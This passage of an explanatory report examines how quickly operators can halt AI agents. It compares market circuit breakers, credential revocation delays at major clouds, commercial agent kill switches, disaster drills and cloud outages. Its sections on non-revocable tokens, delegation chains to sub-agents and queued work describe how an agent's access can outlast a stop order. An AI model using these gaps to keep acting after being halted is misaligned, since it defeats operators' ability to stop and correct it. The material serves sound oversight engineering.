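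CME had built this control, which it calls stop logic, to interrupt chain reactions among *stop-loss* orders, which investors leave to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. CME Group (2010) stated that participants could still enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, and credited this with the rally that followed. CME was praising its own control, however, and one cannot tell from a single event what prices would have done without it. According to the FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the book than before.

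The pause did not stop the fund manager's algorithm, which had done so much of the selling. It kept selling until 2:51, more than five minutes later, when the market was already rising. But CME had halted order matching long enough for other people to respond, and this seems to have been sufficient.

If the software pauses trading because of a harmless movement, traders lose only five seconds, so an exchange can let it act without asking anyone. It is much harder to let an automatic trigger withdraw a service from all its customers for an unknown period. But five seconds gives people very little time to find out what is happening. The regulators' joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The SEC chose a longer stop for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked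 May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes rules of June 2010 under which exchanges halted a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the preceding five minutes.

The five controls compare as follows. The last column gives times from the EU regulations, except for the length of CME's pause.

| Control | What sets it off | What it stops | What it leaves open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
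| Pre-trade limit | Software at the broker or firm, then at the exchange | An order that breaks the limit | Harmful orders within the limit | Acts before the order enters the book |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | A lost connection | The firm's waiting orders | A faulty program that stays connected; trades | No limit set |
| Firm's kill function | The firm's staff | Any or all of its waiting orders, on every venue | The program itself; trades | "Immediately" |
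| Exchange's kill switch | The exchange, sometimes at the firm's or regulator's request | The firm's waiting orders on that exchange | Orders elsewhere; trades | No limit set |
| Market pause | Software at the exchange | All trading in a contract or share | The programs, which can carry on afterwards | Lasted five seconds at CME in 2010 |

### Capabilities, times and tests

Most of the legal provisions on these controls require a capability but set no numerical limit on how long a stop may take. Rule 15c3-5, in its 2011 text, requires a broker to have limits and to review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the limits comply with the rule. It does not mention a kill switch or a stop time. The EU regulations require both firms and venues to have kill functions, but their most specific timing requirement is "immediately".

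The rules are more exact about alerts, which monitoring systems at both firms and venues must generate in real time, within five seconds of the event. This limit covers only the first part of detection time. Citigroup's alerts in 2022 appeared almost at once, but the staff watching the screen did not act on them. At Everbright, even a five-second alert would have come too late. After an alert, the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible".

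The venue regulation also requires exchanges to be able to resume trading within about two hours of a disruptive incident. Regulators have set no numerical target for how quickly firms must stop a program.

Testing requirements are more extensive. Each year a firm must assess its trading systems and controls and write a validation report, which its senior management approves. The assessment includes a stress test, run away from live systems, at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The kill function and other controls must withstand this load. A firm could pass the test without recording how long staff take to decide to use the kill function. The load may also be too light, because a runaway program could send more than twice as many messages as the recent peak.

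Other tests come closer to checking how people carry out a stop. Firms must test their business continuity arrangements annually, including those for shutting down an algorithm. They must also periodically test their emergency contact procedures for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. Venues must test their automatic halts before introducing them and periodically afterwards. An independent assessor, or a department other than the one responsible, must evaluate a venue's performance and capacity. None of these rules requires anyone to time a stop from the first bad order to the last.

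### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors have recently examined pre-trade limits closely but have paid much less attention to how quickly firms can halt a program. The flash crash that Citigroup's order set off in 2022 led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' limits across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built the limits into their trading, but ESMA found practices "often divergent and not always robust". It responded in a 2026 briefing with more detailed expectations for testing. Firms should test their limits before using them, after a major change to the algorithm that contains them, and after any incident suggesting they do not work as designed. They should also keep statistics on how often the limits trigger. ESMA lists a change to the logic of a kill switch among the reasons to consider retesting a trading system.

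All ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review had adequate pre-trade controls, but the review found weaknesses in organisation and testing. Some firms had not clearly recorded who owned a control, and in some cases the inventory of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. An engineer who needs to stop an algorithm quickly would want to know both. Some firms ran simulations that covered too narrow a range of market conditions, and those using other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations. Neither the FCA's published findings nor ESMA's briefing contains a measured stop time.

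American cases have exposed gaps in what the limits cover. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange found weak controls at the broker, and earlier at its predecessor Cowen, between November 2021 and April 2026. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* explains that one price limit did not apply to orders that clients had amended electronically. A test that sent only new orders would have missed this. The limit was also set at 5 per cent for some shares, although the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3 per cent. Other brokers have had similar problems. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists unreasonable credit and capital thresholds among the findings of FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

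Testing one firm at a time can also miss failures in the links between firms. In April 2025, US tariff announcements brought record traffic to trading apps in Germany, and several failed. Each institution had told the regulator BaFin that its systems could handle peak load, but the connections between brokers' systems became bottlenecks, according to Finance Magnates' *BaFin Wants Brokers to Stress-Test Systems After April Trading Breakdown*. BaFin now expects continuous tests at several times normal capacity. Although these were outages rather than failed stops, an order to cancel may have to cross the same links.

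The Dutch regulator AFM announced in April 2026 that it would request validation reports from a number of firms in the third quarter. Its *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) also lets firms omit the article on business continuity from their annual self-assessment, because a newer EU law on digital resilience covers the subject. That article contains the arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, so the reports may no longer include evidence of shutdown tests.

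### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Market controls apply to AI trading systems with little change. ESMA notes that some firms already use generative AI and other machine learning to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often with no human intervention. A limit on order value works the same way whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced the signal. ESMA also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Many companies that run agents on another company's model would find the same power useful.

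The single gateway is the market control with the strongest parallel for AI agents. An agent, like a trading program, can act faster than a person can follow. Rule 15c3-5 dealt with that speed by making every order pass through a checkpoint that the customer did not control. A company can similarly route an agent's tool calls through one server that applies limits and can refuse all of them at once. The EU also requires each order to be traceable to an algorithm and a person, and a company can do the same for agents by giving each one its own credential instead of a shared one.

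Trading is easier to halt from outside than an agent is, because shares trade on a limited number of venues, and each venue can refuse a firm's orders whatever the firm's own software does. An agent may use email, a code repository, a payment service and a rented server in the same hour, and no single outside party can suspend it from all four. An order also spends time in an order book, where somebody can still cancel it, whereas an agent's command to delete a file usually takes effect at once. A company could hold its agent's risky actions in a queue to allow time for cancellation, but this would slow the agent down.

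Each market order also states what to buy or sell and how much, so software can check it against a limit with simple arithmetic. Some agent actions are just as easy to check. A maximum order size, for example, would have blocked the furniture wholesaler's first bad order. Such a limit is much harder to write for an email or a change to a program, because a harmful one can have the same length and destination as a useful one.

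## How long does access last after a credential is revoked?

A company that runs an AI agent can cut off the agent's access from the outside, much as an exchange can cut off a trading firm. *Credential revocation* means cancelling a key, token or permission so that services refuse it.

Revoking an agent's credentials is often quicker than stopping the model, which usually belongs to another firm, runs in many copies and serves other customers. The company that runs the agent normally controls most of its credentials and can cancel them without the developer's help and without finding the machine the agent is running on. But a cancellation takes time to reach every server that checks the credential, and some tokens can't be cancelled and stay valid until they expire.

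### How services check a credential

A program usually logs in with a long-lived secret, such as a key, and receives a *token*, a string of characters that it attaches to each later request. Many services look up the token in the issuer's records on every request, so a cancelled token stops working as soon as those records change. The lookup slows each request by adding a trip across the network, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026).

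Other services rely on a signature instead. The issuer writes an expiry time into the token and signs it cryptographically, and the service verifies the signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service does not find out if the issuer revokes the token, so it accepts the token until the expiry time. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react when an administrator deletes a user's account, because it waits for the user's existing token to expire.

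One compromise is to give signed tokens very short lives. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* suggests about five minutes, after which the agent must request a new one and the issuer can refuse. But frequent renewals slow the agent down. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk.

Microsoft now uses *continuous access evaluation*, in which the token issuer notifies services of important changes, such as an administrator disabling an account. Each service keeps these notices and checks every token against them, so it can refuse a token before it expires. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the system became generally available in January 2022.

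Operators can also leave the token alone and remove the caller's permissions. The token identifies the caller, and a separate policy lists what that caller may do. If the service checks the policy on every request, it can refuse a caller whose token is still valid. Amazon and Google rely on this for tokens that can't be revoked.

### Lifetimes and delays at the three largest clouds

An agent on Amazon Web Services (AWS) can work under a *role*, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited session. According to AWS, sessions last one hour by default and can last up to 12 hours. Some other temporary credentials last up to 36 hours (AWS, *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*). AWS cannot revoke temporary credentials after issuing them, but it evaluates their permissions at each use (AWS, *Permissions for temporary security credentials*). An operator can therefore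 end the agent's access by removing the role's permissions, which may take a few minutes to take effect.

AWS also offers a button that denies all permissions to sessions that began before a cut-off time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the new policy is still spreading through AWS's systems.

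The button alone may not halt an agent. A program that takes on the role again after the cut-off receives working credentials, so the operator must also remove its right to use the role. Long-term keys also keep working, because requests signed with them carry no issue time to compare with the cut-off. Everyone else using the role loses access too.

An operator can deny a single session by its identifier without cutting off the role's other users. This is harder when the agent has used one role to take on another, because the session's name can change. AWS lets customers attach a "source identity" that stays the same through the chain, but someone has to set it when the first session starts. A company that has not done this may have to choose between searching the logs for the session and cutting off every user of the role.

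Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues tokens that last one hour by default. With continuous access evaluation, they last up to 28 hours, but Microsoft aims for services to react to a critical event almost at once. It warns that this may take up to 15 minutes. The first services to take part were Exchange, Teams and SharePoint, and the system does not cover guest accounts. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled software account can also lose access to Microsoft Graph, the main route to a company's Microsoft 365 data, within minutes. This only works for some types of account, and the program must have requested the feature.

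The delay also depends on what the administrator changes. Disabling an account or revoking its sessions counts as a critical event, but removing the account from a group or editing the company's access policy may take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange. Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions when a change cannot wait.

Longer-lived tokens make the notices more important. A service that receives a notice refuses the token within 15 minutes, rather than after up to an hour, but if the notice never arrives, the token could last 27 hours longer than a standard one. Microsoft maintains that the longer lifetime does not weaken security, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

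Google Cloud's *Token types* lists one-hour tokens for human users, which an administrator can revoke. Once revoked, they typically stop working within a few seconds, according to the blog post *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023). Tokens for *service accounts*, which are accounts for software, last an hour by default but can last up to 12, and nobody can revoke them. Google has also created a separate kind of identity for AI agents, with tokens that last an hour by default and that nobody can revoke.

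To stop an agent on Google Cloud, the operator therefore has to remove its permissions. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes for policy changes, and potentially seven minutes or longer. Group membership changes typically take several minutes and potentially hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one. Editing the policy itself is usually the faster way to stop an agent, even if the company normally manages access through groups.

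These are the main figures:

| Credential | Lifetime if nobody intervenes | How to end access early | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 1 hour by default, up to 12 hours | Deny older sessions, or remove the role's permissions | Up to a few minutes |
| Microsoft token, standard | 1 hour by default | Refuse to renew it | Until expiry |
| Microsoft token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Disable the account or revoke its sessions | Up to 15 minutes |
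| Google user token | 1 hour | Revoke it | A few seconds, as of 2023 |
| Google service account token | 1 hour by default, up to 12 hours | Remove the account's permissions | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google agent identity token | 1 hour by default | Remove the agent's permissions | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |

Most of these figures are the providers' own estimates, and none is a guarantee. The delays occur because large cloud services are *eventually consistent*, meaning that a change spreads gradually and different servers give different answers in the meantime.

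### Deleted keys that still worked

An independent test in 2026 found a much longer delay for one common credential. A Google API key is a string that lets a program use services such as Google Maps or the Gemini AI models. When a customer deleted one, Google's website stated that the key could no longer make requests. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials that the security company Aikido ran over two days. In each trial, the testers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. They measured the time from the deletion to the last request Google accepted.

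The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median about 16. For comparison, Citigroup's trader in 2022 took less than 14 minutes to notice the problem and complete the stop.

Acceptance fell unevenly. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79 per cent of requests in one trial and 5 per cent in another. In five more trials, the testers sent requests from machines in the United States, Europe and Asia at once. The typical acceptance rate over the whole delay was 22 per cent from Asia and about 49 per cent from each of the other two regions. Leon could not tell from outside Google why the regions differed.

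This unevenness makes verification difficult. Suppose an engineer deletes a key and sends one test request while Google is still accepting 5 per cent of them. The request has a 95 per cent chance of being refused, and the engineer may then conclude that the key no longer works. If each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, even ten test requests will all fail about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Leon recommends treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's recorded usage throughout.

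Thirty minutes is a sensible allowance, but ten trials cannot establish a maximum. If later deletions behaved like those ten, access after the next one would have a one-in-eleven chance of lasting longer than in any of the trials. The testers also noted that a different rate of requests might have revealed a longer delay.

Google's other credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. Gemini keys in a newer format lasted about a minute, and service account keys lasted about five seconds. Leon reasonably concludes that Google could fix the delay for ordinary API keys, since the faster types run at the same scale. But the five-second figure applies only to the key a program uses to obtain or sign tokens. According to Google's documentation, service account tokens already in use stay valid until they expire.

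Leon cites an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that an AWS access key kept working for four seconds after it was deleted. Google initially declined to fix the delay with its API keys, but reopened the report on 22 May 2026 and gave it top priority, so that delay may have since shortened.

According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, customers can restore a deleted key for 30 days, although the restored key may take a few minutes to work everywhere. An engineer who suspects that a key is compromised can therefore delete it before being sure.

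### When does the last of three credentials fail?

An agent that does useful work usually needs several credentials, and it can keep acting until the last one fails. For each credential, access ends at expiry or when the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

time until the last credential fails = the largest value, over all credentials, of min(time left before expiry, revocation delay)

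Suppose the furniture wholesaler's agent holds three credentials when the order to stop arrives. It uses an AWS role to read stock files and a staff member's Microsoft account to write emails. It also has a signed token for a supplier's ordering system, and it has given a copy to a sub-agent that it launched to place orders. The supplier's system checks only the token's signature and expiry time.

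| Credential | Full lifetime | Time left | Revocation delay (assumed) | Access ends with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 12 hours | 9 hours | 5 minutes | After 5 minutes |
| Microsoft token | 28 hours | 24 hours | 15 minutes | After 15 minutes |
| Supplier's token, also held by the sub-agent | 1 hour | 40 minutes | Cannot be revoked | After 40 minutes |

With expiry alone, the wholesaler waits for the Microsoft token:

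max(9 hours, 24 hours, 40 minutes) = 24 hours

With active revocation, it waits for the supplier's:

max(5 minutes, 15 minutes, 40 minutes) = 40 minutes

Revocation cuts the time until all access ends from a day to 40 minutes, and the credential with the shortest lifetime becomes the last to stop working. If the supplier issued five-minute tokens, all access would end within 15 minutes.

Both results assume that the wholesaler blocks renewals at the moment of the order. Otherwise the agent could replace each token before it ran out, and expiry would never end its access. The calculation also assumes that staff revoke everything at once. Suppose instead that the supplier issues five-minute tokens and that one engineer, working alone, spends five minutes on each provider's website before the revocation starts. If the engineer starts with AWS, the Microsoft revocation starts after ten minutes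 and takes effect by minute 25, whereas starting with Microsoft puts both revocations in effect by minute 20. Starting with the provider that has the longest delay therefore ends all access sooner.

A credential missing from the company's list would make the calculation wrong. An ordinary API key has no expiry date unless somebody sets one, so a forgotten key could keep working for months.

### Sub-agents and credentials from other firms

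The supplier's token was hard to deal with partly because the agent had given away a copy. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that stopping a parent agent does not stop the sub-agents and parallel jobs it has already started, or revoke the keys it has handed out.

Some new token designs make revocation harder still by letting an agent produce a more restricted version of its own token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. This is quick, and it keeps the sub-agent from doing more than its parent could. But the issuer may have no record of the new token, and the sub-agent may have passed on a version of its own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation down such a chain as a largely unsolved problem. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, leaves revocation to a later version and relies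 on tokens that last less than an hour.

Even short-lived tokens can add up to a long delay. Suppose each agent can give its sub-agent a fresh five-minute token. After the operator cuts off the top agent, that agent's current token still works for up to five minutes. Just before the token expires, the agent can issue another five-minute token to the next agent down, which can do the same. A chain of four agents could then keep some access for up to 20 minutes. A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from would limit the delay to five minutes.

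Another design, heartbeat-bound credentials, requires the parent agent to keep proving that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials of all the agents below it lapse after a set time, according to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), so the operator does not need to find every sub-agent. However, this method depends on the loss of a signal, as an exchange's cancel-on-disconnect does, so the operator must still stop the parent or block its proofs.

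Limiting how many times a token can be used may suit fast agents better than limiting how long it lasts. At the speed of Citigroup's runaway router in 2021, about 600 orders a second, a five-minute token would allow 180,000 orders. A token limited to 50 orders would stop working after the 50th, however late the revocation arrived. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends such limits for this reason. A drawback is that busy agents need new tokens more often.

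Tying a token to one machine or program also helps. Google supports tying an agent's token to a digital certificate, so a program without that certificate can't use a copy of the token. A sub-agent would then need its own identity, which the operator could see and switch off.

When an agent uses credentials from another firm, the operator depends on the issuer's rules. Google, for example, exchanges logins from outside identity providers for its own tokens. The outside token can be revoked only if its provider allows it. Nobody can revoke the Google token that the agent receives in return, and for software it lasts as long as the outside token would have. An operator who cancels the outside login therefore still has to remove the agent's permissions at Google.

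The wholesaler could phone the supplier and ask it to block the account. That might take less than 40 minutes, but only if the wholesaler knew whom to call and the supplier's staff believed the caller.

### Work that no longer needs the agent's credentials

An agent may also have started work that will continue after all its credentials stop working. The wholesaler's scheduler, for example, kept sending orders that the agents had already queued. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program exit. All three steps succeed, but a worker program elsewhere picks up the message and completes the reservation.

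No step by itself shows that the system has completely stopped. A cancelled task may only mean that a service has received the request to cancel, as in MCP and A2A, two standards through which agents use tools and pass tasks to one another. Revoking a token doesn't show whether work that a service accepted earlier has stopped, and when a program exits, other programs it started may still be running.

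Deleting everything the agent has touched would be safer in one respect but could do other damage. In Zhu and Wang's example, the worker program also serves a second, authorized user, whose work would stop if an operator shut the program down.

The proposed solution is to check authority at the last possible moment. The operator closes the agent's current grant of authority, so nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every service that could carry out an action for the agent then installs a "fence", which refuses any action that still depends on the closed grant. At the wholesaler, the scheduler would check each queued order just before sending it. It would drop the agent's orders and send those from the purchasing staff.

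The services also report what they accepted before their fences were in place, and the system matches the messages one service sent with those another received. Otherwise, two services could both report having no work left while a message was still in transit between them. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. This is stricter than checking that the agent shows no activity.

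Zhu and Wang tested the idea in 17 simulated cases, and all of them ended as expected. A late action still went through in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the operator closed the grant but installed no fence. The services rejected the late action in both runs where the operator closed the grant and installed a fence. The simulation involved no real providers, so it does not show how long the process would take in practice. If an outside service offers no fence, expiry time or way to check its status, the operator cannot prove that the agent's work there has ended.

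### What agent kill switches do

Several companies now sell controls that stop an agent by blocking its identity. These controls differ mainly in where they apply the block and how much they leave for the customer to do.

Okta, which manages logins for other companies, describes its kill switch as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. After all three steps, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. Okta plans to add automatic triggering, but for now it tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The kill switch may reduce execution time, but the customer still has to detect the problem and decide to halt the agent.

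According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can disable a single agent or the blueprint for a type of agent. A company-wide policy can also refuse new tokens to every agent identity at once. However, agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may not have an agent identity, so this policy could miss them. Microsoft advises customers to run such policies in a trial mode before enforcing them. A company that hasn't done this before an emergency must either spend time on a trial or accept unknown side effects.

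MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch instead blocks the agent at *model proxies*, which are gateways like the wholesaler's. Axios describes the product as blocking any credentials the agent needs, but MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a narrower block, in which the proxies refuse requests from the agent's identity. An agent that loses its model this way cannot plan further steps, but a token it holds for a supplier's website would still be valid, and another program with a copy could use it.

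The block also depends on the customer installing the policy on every proxy and giving each agent a unique identity. A companion product watches the traffic and flags suspicious behaviour, but only if the customer has set up rules for it. This may shorten detection time considerably. A person must still review the flag and confirm the block, so an agent flagged on a Saturday afternoon keeps running until somebody does.

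MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate when a signal is ambiguous, and that they will act sooner if a stop can be reversed and a mistake causes only a few seconds of downtime. This is plausible for an agent that answers questions, but less so for one in the middle of a payment. MuleSoft gives no measured stop time, but it advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that is not in live use.

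| Control | Detection | Decision | Execution | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta's kill switch | Customer sets up its own alerts | Customer writes its own procedure | Three manual steps | Existing tokens, unless revoked separately |
| Microsoft's agent controls | Separate monitoring | Administrator decides; trial mode shows side effects in advance | One agent, a type of agent or all agent identities | Older agents without an agent identity |
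| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | Companion product flags behaviour that matches the customer's rules | A person reviews the flag; the block is easy to undo | Block at every proxy with the policy | Credentials for other services; proxies without the policy |

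## What have drills and outages shown about emergency controls in large cloud systems?

Kill switches for AI agents are new, and their makers have published few measurements. Large cloud companies have relied on emergency controls for much longer, in services that run on thousands of machines at once, as a popular AI model does. These companies rehearse failures, and after a serious outage they often publish a timeline accurate to the minute.

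In most of these outages, a company's own change broke its service. The harm was failed requests or crashed machines, so the closest equivalent to the stop time is the time from the first failure until the company removed or disabled the cause everywhere.

### How a chaos experiment works

*Chaos engineering* means deliberately causing faults in a system to find out whether it can withstand them. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* (2019), a short statement of the method, describes an experiment in four steps. Engineers first choose a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally, called its *steady state*. They predict that the steady state will continue despite a fault. They then introduce the fault in one part of the system, for example by crashing a server or cutting a connection, and leave another part alone for comparison. Finally, they check whether the steady state differs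 between the two parts.

AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering* adds times to the prediction. In one example, a fifth of the machines in a group go down. The engineers predict that alerts will fire within three minutes, that the machines will recover within five and that the programs on them will be handling traffic within eight. If the alert takes nine minutes, the team knows it needs to speed up alerting.

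The experiment also needs limits. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly prefers real customer traffic, because systems behave differently in a test environment, but it makes engineers responsible for containing the damage. AWS is more cautious and recommends starting outside the live service, then moving to the live service during quiet hours, with artificial requests if real ones are too risky. Engineers set *stop conditions* in advance, such as a maximum error rate, and AWS's fault-injection tool ends the experiment if the system reaches one. These conditions act as a small kill switch, and AWS advises checking beforehand that they work. When the experiment ends, the team must return the system to its original state.

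Most chaos experiments check that a service keeps running. A team testing whether it could stop a system would need a different measure of normal behaviour. At the furniture wholesaler, error rates and response times would have looked fine because every wrong order went through successfully, but the value of orders per minute would have shown the problem at once.

### Game days

A *game day* is a scheduled exercise in which a team causes a failure on purpose and times the response. It tests people and procedures as well as software. AWS's *REL12-BP05 Conduct game days regularly* recommends involving the teams who would handle a real incident and having them act exactly as they would in one. Its list of common mistakes includes documenting a procedure without ever exercising it and leaving out business decision makers. Leaving them out would matter at the wholesaler, where the purchasing director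 gave the order to stop.

In its general guidance, AWS advises organisers to tell everyone the date, time and scenario of an exercise. When the AWS team that builds the fault-injection tool runs its own exercises, the operator who has to respond knows that an exercise is taking place but not what will fail. One person writes the plan, and a runner, who may be the same person, causes the fault and records the response as it happens. Withholding the scenario is better for measuring detection and decision time, because an engineer who already knows it doesn't have to detect the fault.

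The team also sets a target for each exercise, such as fixing the problem within 15 minutes. AWS reports that repeated practice and better instructions cut trainees' response times from hours to minutes, but it gives no individual times. The exercises revealed instructions with incorrect commands, missing steps and references to logs that were out of date. The team runs its game days on a copy of the live service, and people may act faster there because a wrong command cannot hurt a customer.

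Google's reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The organisers keep some key experts and leaders out of the exercise to see whether everyone else can manage. Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes a drill that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by taking down a data centre. Because the imagined earthquake was so close, the organisers also disconnected the headquarters, which defeated the teams that had moved their services to their own workstations. Losing the data centre also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

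Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the setting that redirected them depended on a system the drill had taken down. A system for tracking approvals switched over correctly, but everyone who could approve anything was at the disconnected headquarters. Only those same people could name replacements.

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the written plan for emergency communications and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it in the next drill, and Google discovered that the call could hold only 40. In another exercise, a data centre on backup power needed a large amount of diesel. Its staff could not find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

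None of these faults would have shown up in a test of the software alone, and several would have lengthened the decision time in a real emergency. However, DiRT has caused accidental outages and some lost revenue, even though Google requires a plan for reversing each test and staffs a command centre to watch them all. A service that is certain to fail a test may skip it and count as having failed, but no service may skip a test by claiming that it would pass.

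### Switching off a data centre

Some companies have practised disconnecting or switching off an entire site. Dropbox physically unplugged its San Jose data centre from the rest of its network on 18 November 2021, and the service stayed up. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) write in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* that preparing took their team more than a year and the company as a whole more than six.

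Facebook, now Meta, began its "storm" drills in 2014 with a series of small shutdowns, according to AIwire (2016). In a later version, staff moved traffic away from a region, shut down its services in an orderly way and then switched off all the servers. In the first version of that test, the program that managed the shutdown signals, called the orchestrator, shut down too early, according to the engineering conference @Scale (2023). Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a harsher drill that cuts power to a whole region at once. Meta tried this drill on new and small regions before using it on large ones that ran AI systems.

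These drills aim to keep the service running by having other sites take over when one loses power. Success in a test of halting AI would mean almost the opposite. The better a company has prepared for losing a data centre, the less a power cut at one site will do to stop a model that also runs elsewhere.

A real emergency in July 2026 provides times for shutting machines down. A fault in the power supply disabled the cooling in a data centre that Google used in the Netherlands. Google (2026) gives this timeline for VMware Engine, a service that runs customers' own software:

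| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:05 | Network switches trigger high-temperature alerts |
| 18:29 | The room passes the safe operating temperature |
| 19:00 | Staff start shutting down servers and network devices |
| 19:55 | All reachable devices are off |
| 21:24 | Cooling has recovered |
| 02:36 | All customers' systems are healthy again |

Staff began shutting down the VMware machines, which served only 20 customers, almost two hours after the high-temperature alerts, and the shutdown took another 55 minutes. Storage systems at the same site had shut down automatically at 17:32, almost an hour and a half before staff began, and Google now plans to improve automatic shutdown triggering for the VMware machines too. Fifty-five minutes is not the shortest possible time, since staff with customers' data to protect may prefer an orderly shutdown to a fast one. It also covers only the devices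 that staff could reach.

### Google's red button, 12 June 2025

The year before, Google had used a control that engineers had built for a specific fault. Google's full report on the incident, reprinted by Ventrata, an affected customer, gives the time of each step. The incident began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check, along with a "red button" that could switch the check off. The new code had a bug that crashed the program when it encountered a blank field. Google introduced the code region by region, but this didn't expose the bug because no policy had triggered the faulty part.

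On 12 June a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing worldwide. According to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the response went as follows:

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and start preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
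| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete and regions start to recover |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The slowest region, us-central1, recovers fully |

Detection took at most two minutes. If the decision to stop came when the engineers began preparing the button, execution took about 30 of the 40 minutes, with about 15 spent preparing the button and up to 15 more rolling it out. Google found the cause quickly and already had the right control, and it does not explain either delay. In the trading incidents, by contrast, detection or decision seems to have caused most of the delay.

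The outage also hampered customers' own controls. Google (2025) lists its permissions service among the affected products, along with one of the products through which customers use its Gemini models. The outage did not affect rented machines that were already running. An agent on one of those machines, using another company's model, could therefore have kept running while its operator had trouble reaching the settings to remove its permissions.

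### A kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and delivers their pages, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that began when engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They were changing the company's firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the tool did not support the change. The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which tells the software to run another set of rules.

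The kill switch made the software skip that further set of rules, as intended. A later step then tried to read the results of the skipped rules, which caused an error, and visitors to the affected sites saw blank pages. The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The bug had been in the code for many years. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used the kill switch successfully before and followed the standard procedure this time, but had never applied it to an "execute" rule.

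Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as harmed by a system meant to improve reliability. The kill switch's success on one kind of target was poor evidence that it would work on another. Similarly, a developer that suspends individual users every day learns little from doing so about whether it can withdraw a whole model. The outage does not show that kill switches are too dangerous to use.

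The Cloudflare outage lasted 25 minutes. Cloudflare deployed the change at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They began reversing the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached the whole network by 09:12. The control therefore applied and reversed the change quickly, and 21 of the 25 minutes passed between the incident declaration and the start of the reversal.

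Those 21 minutes may not all be decision time. Cloudflare admits in its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, both in this outage and in a longer one that November. If someone had already decided to reverse the change but could not get access, that wait counts as execution time. Cloudflare does not report when the decision was made, so decision time and execution time cannot be separated.

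### Controls that fail along with the system

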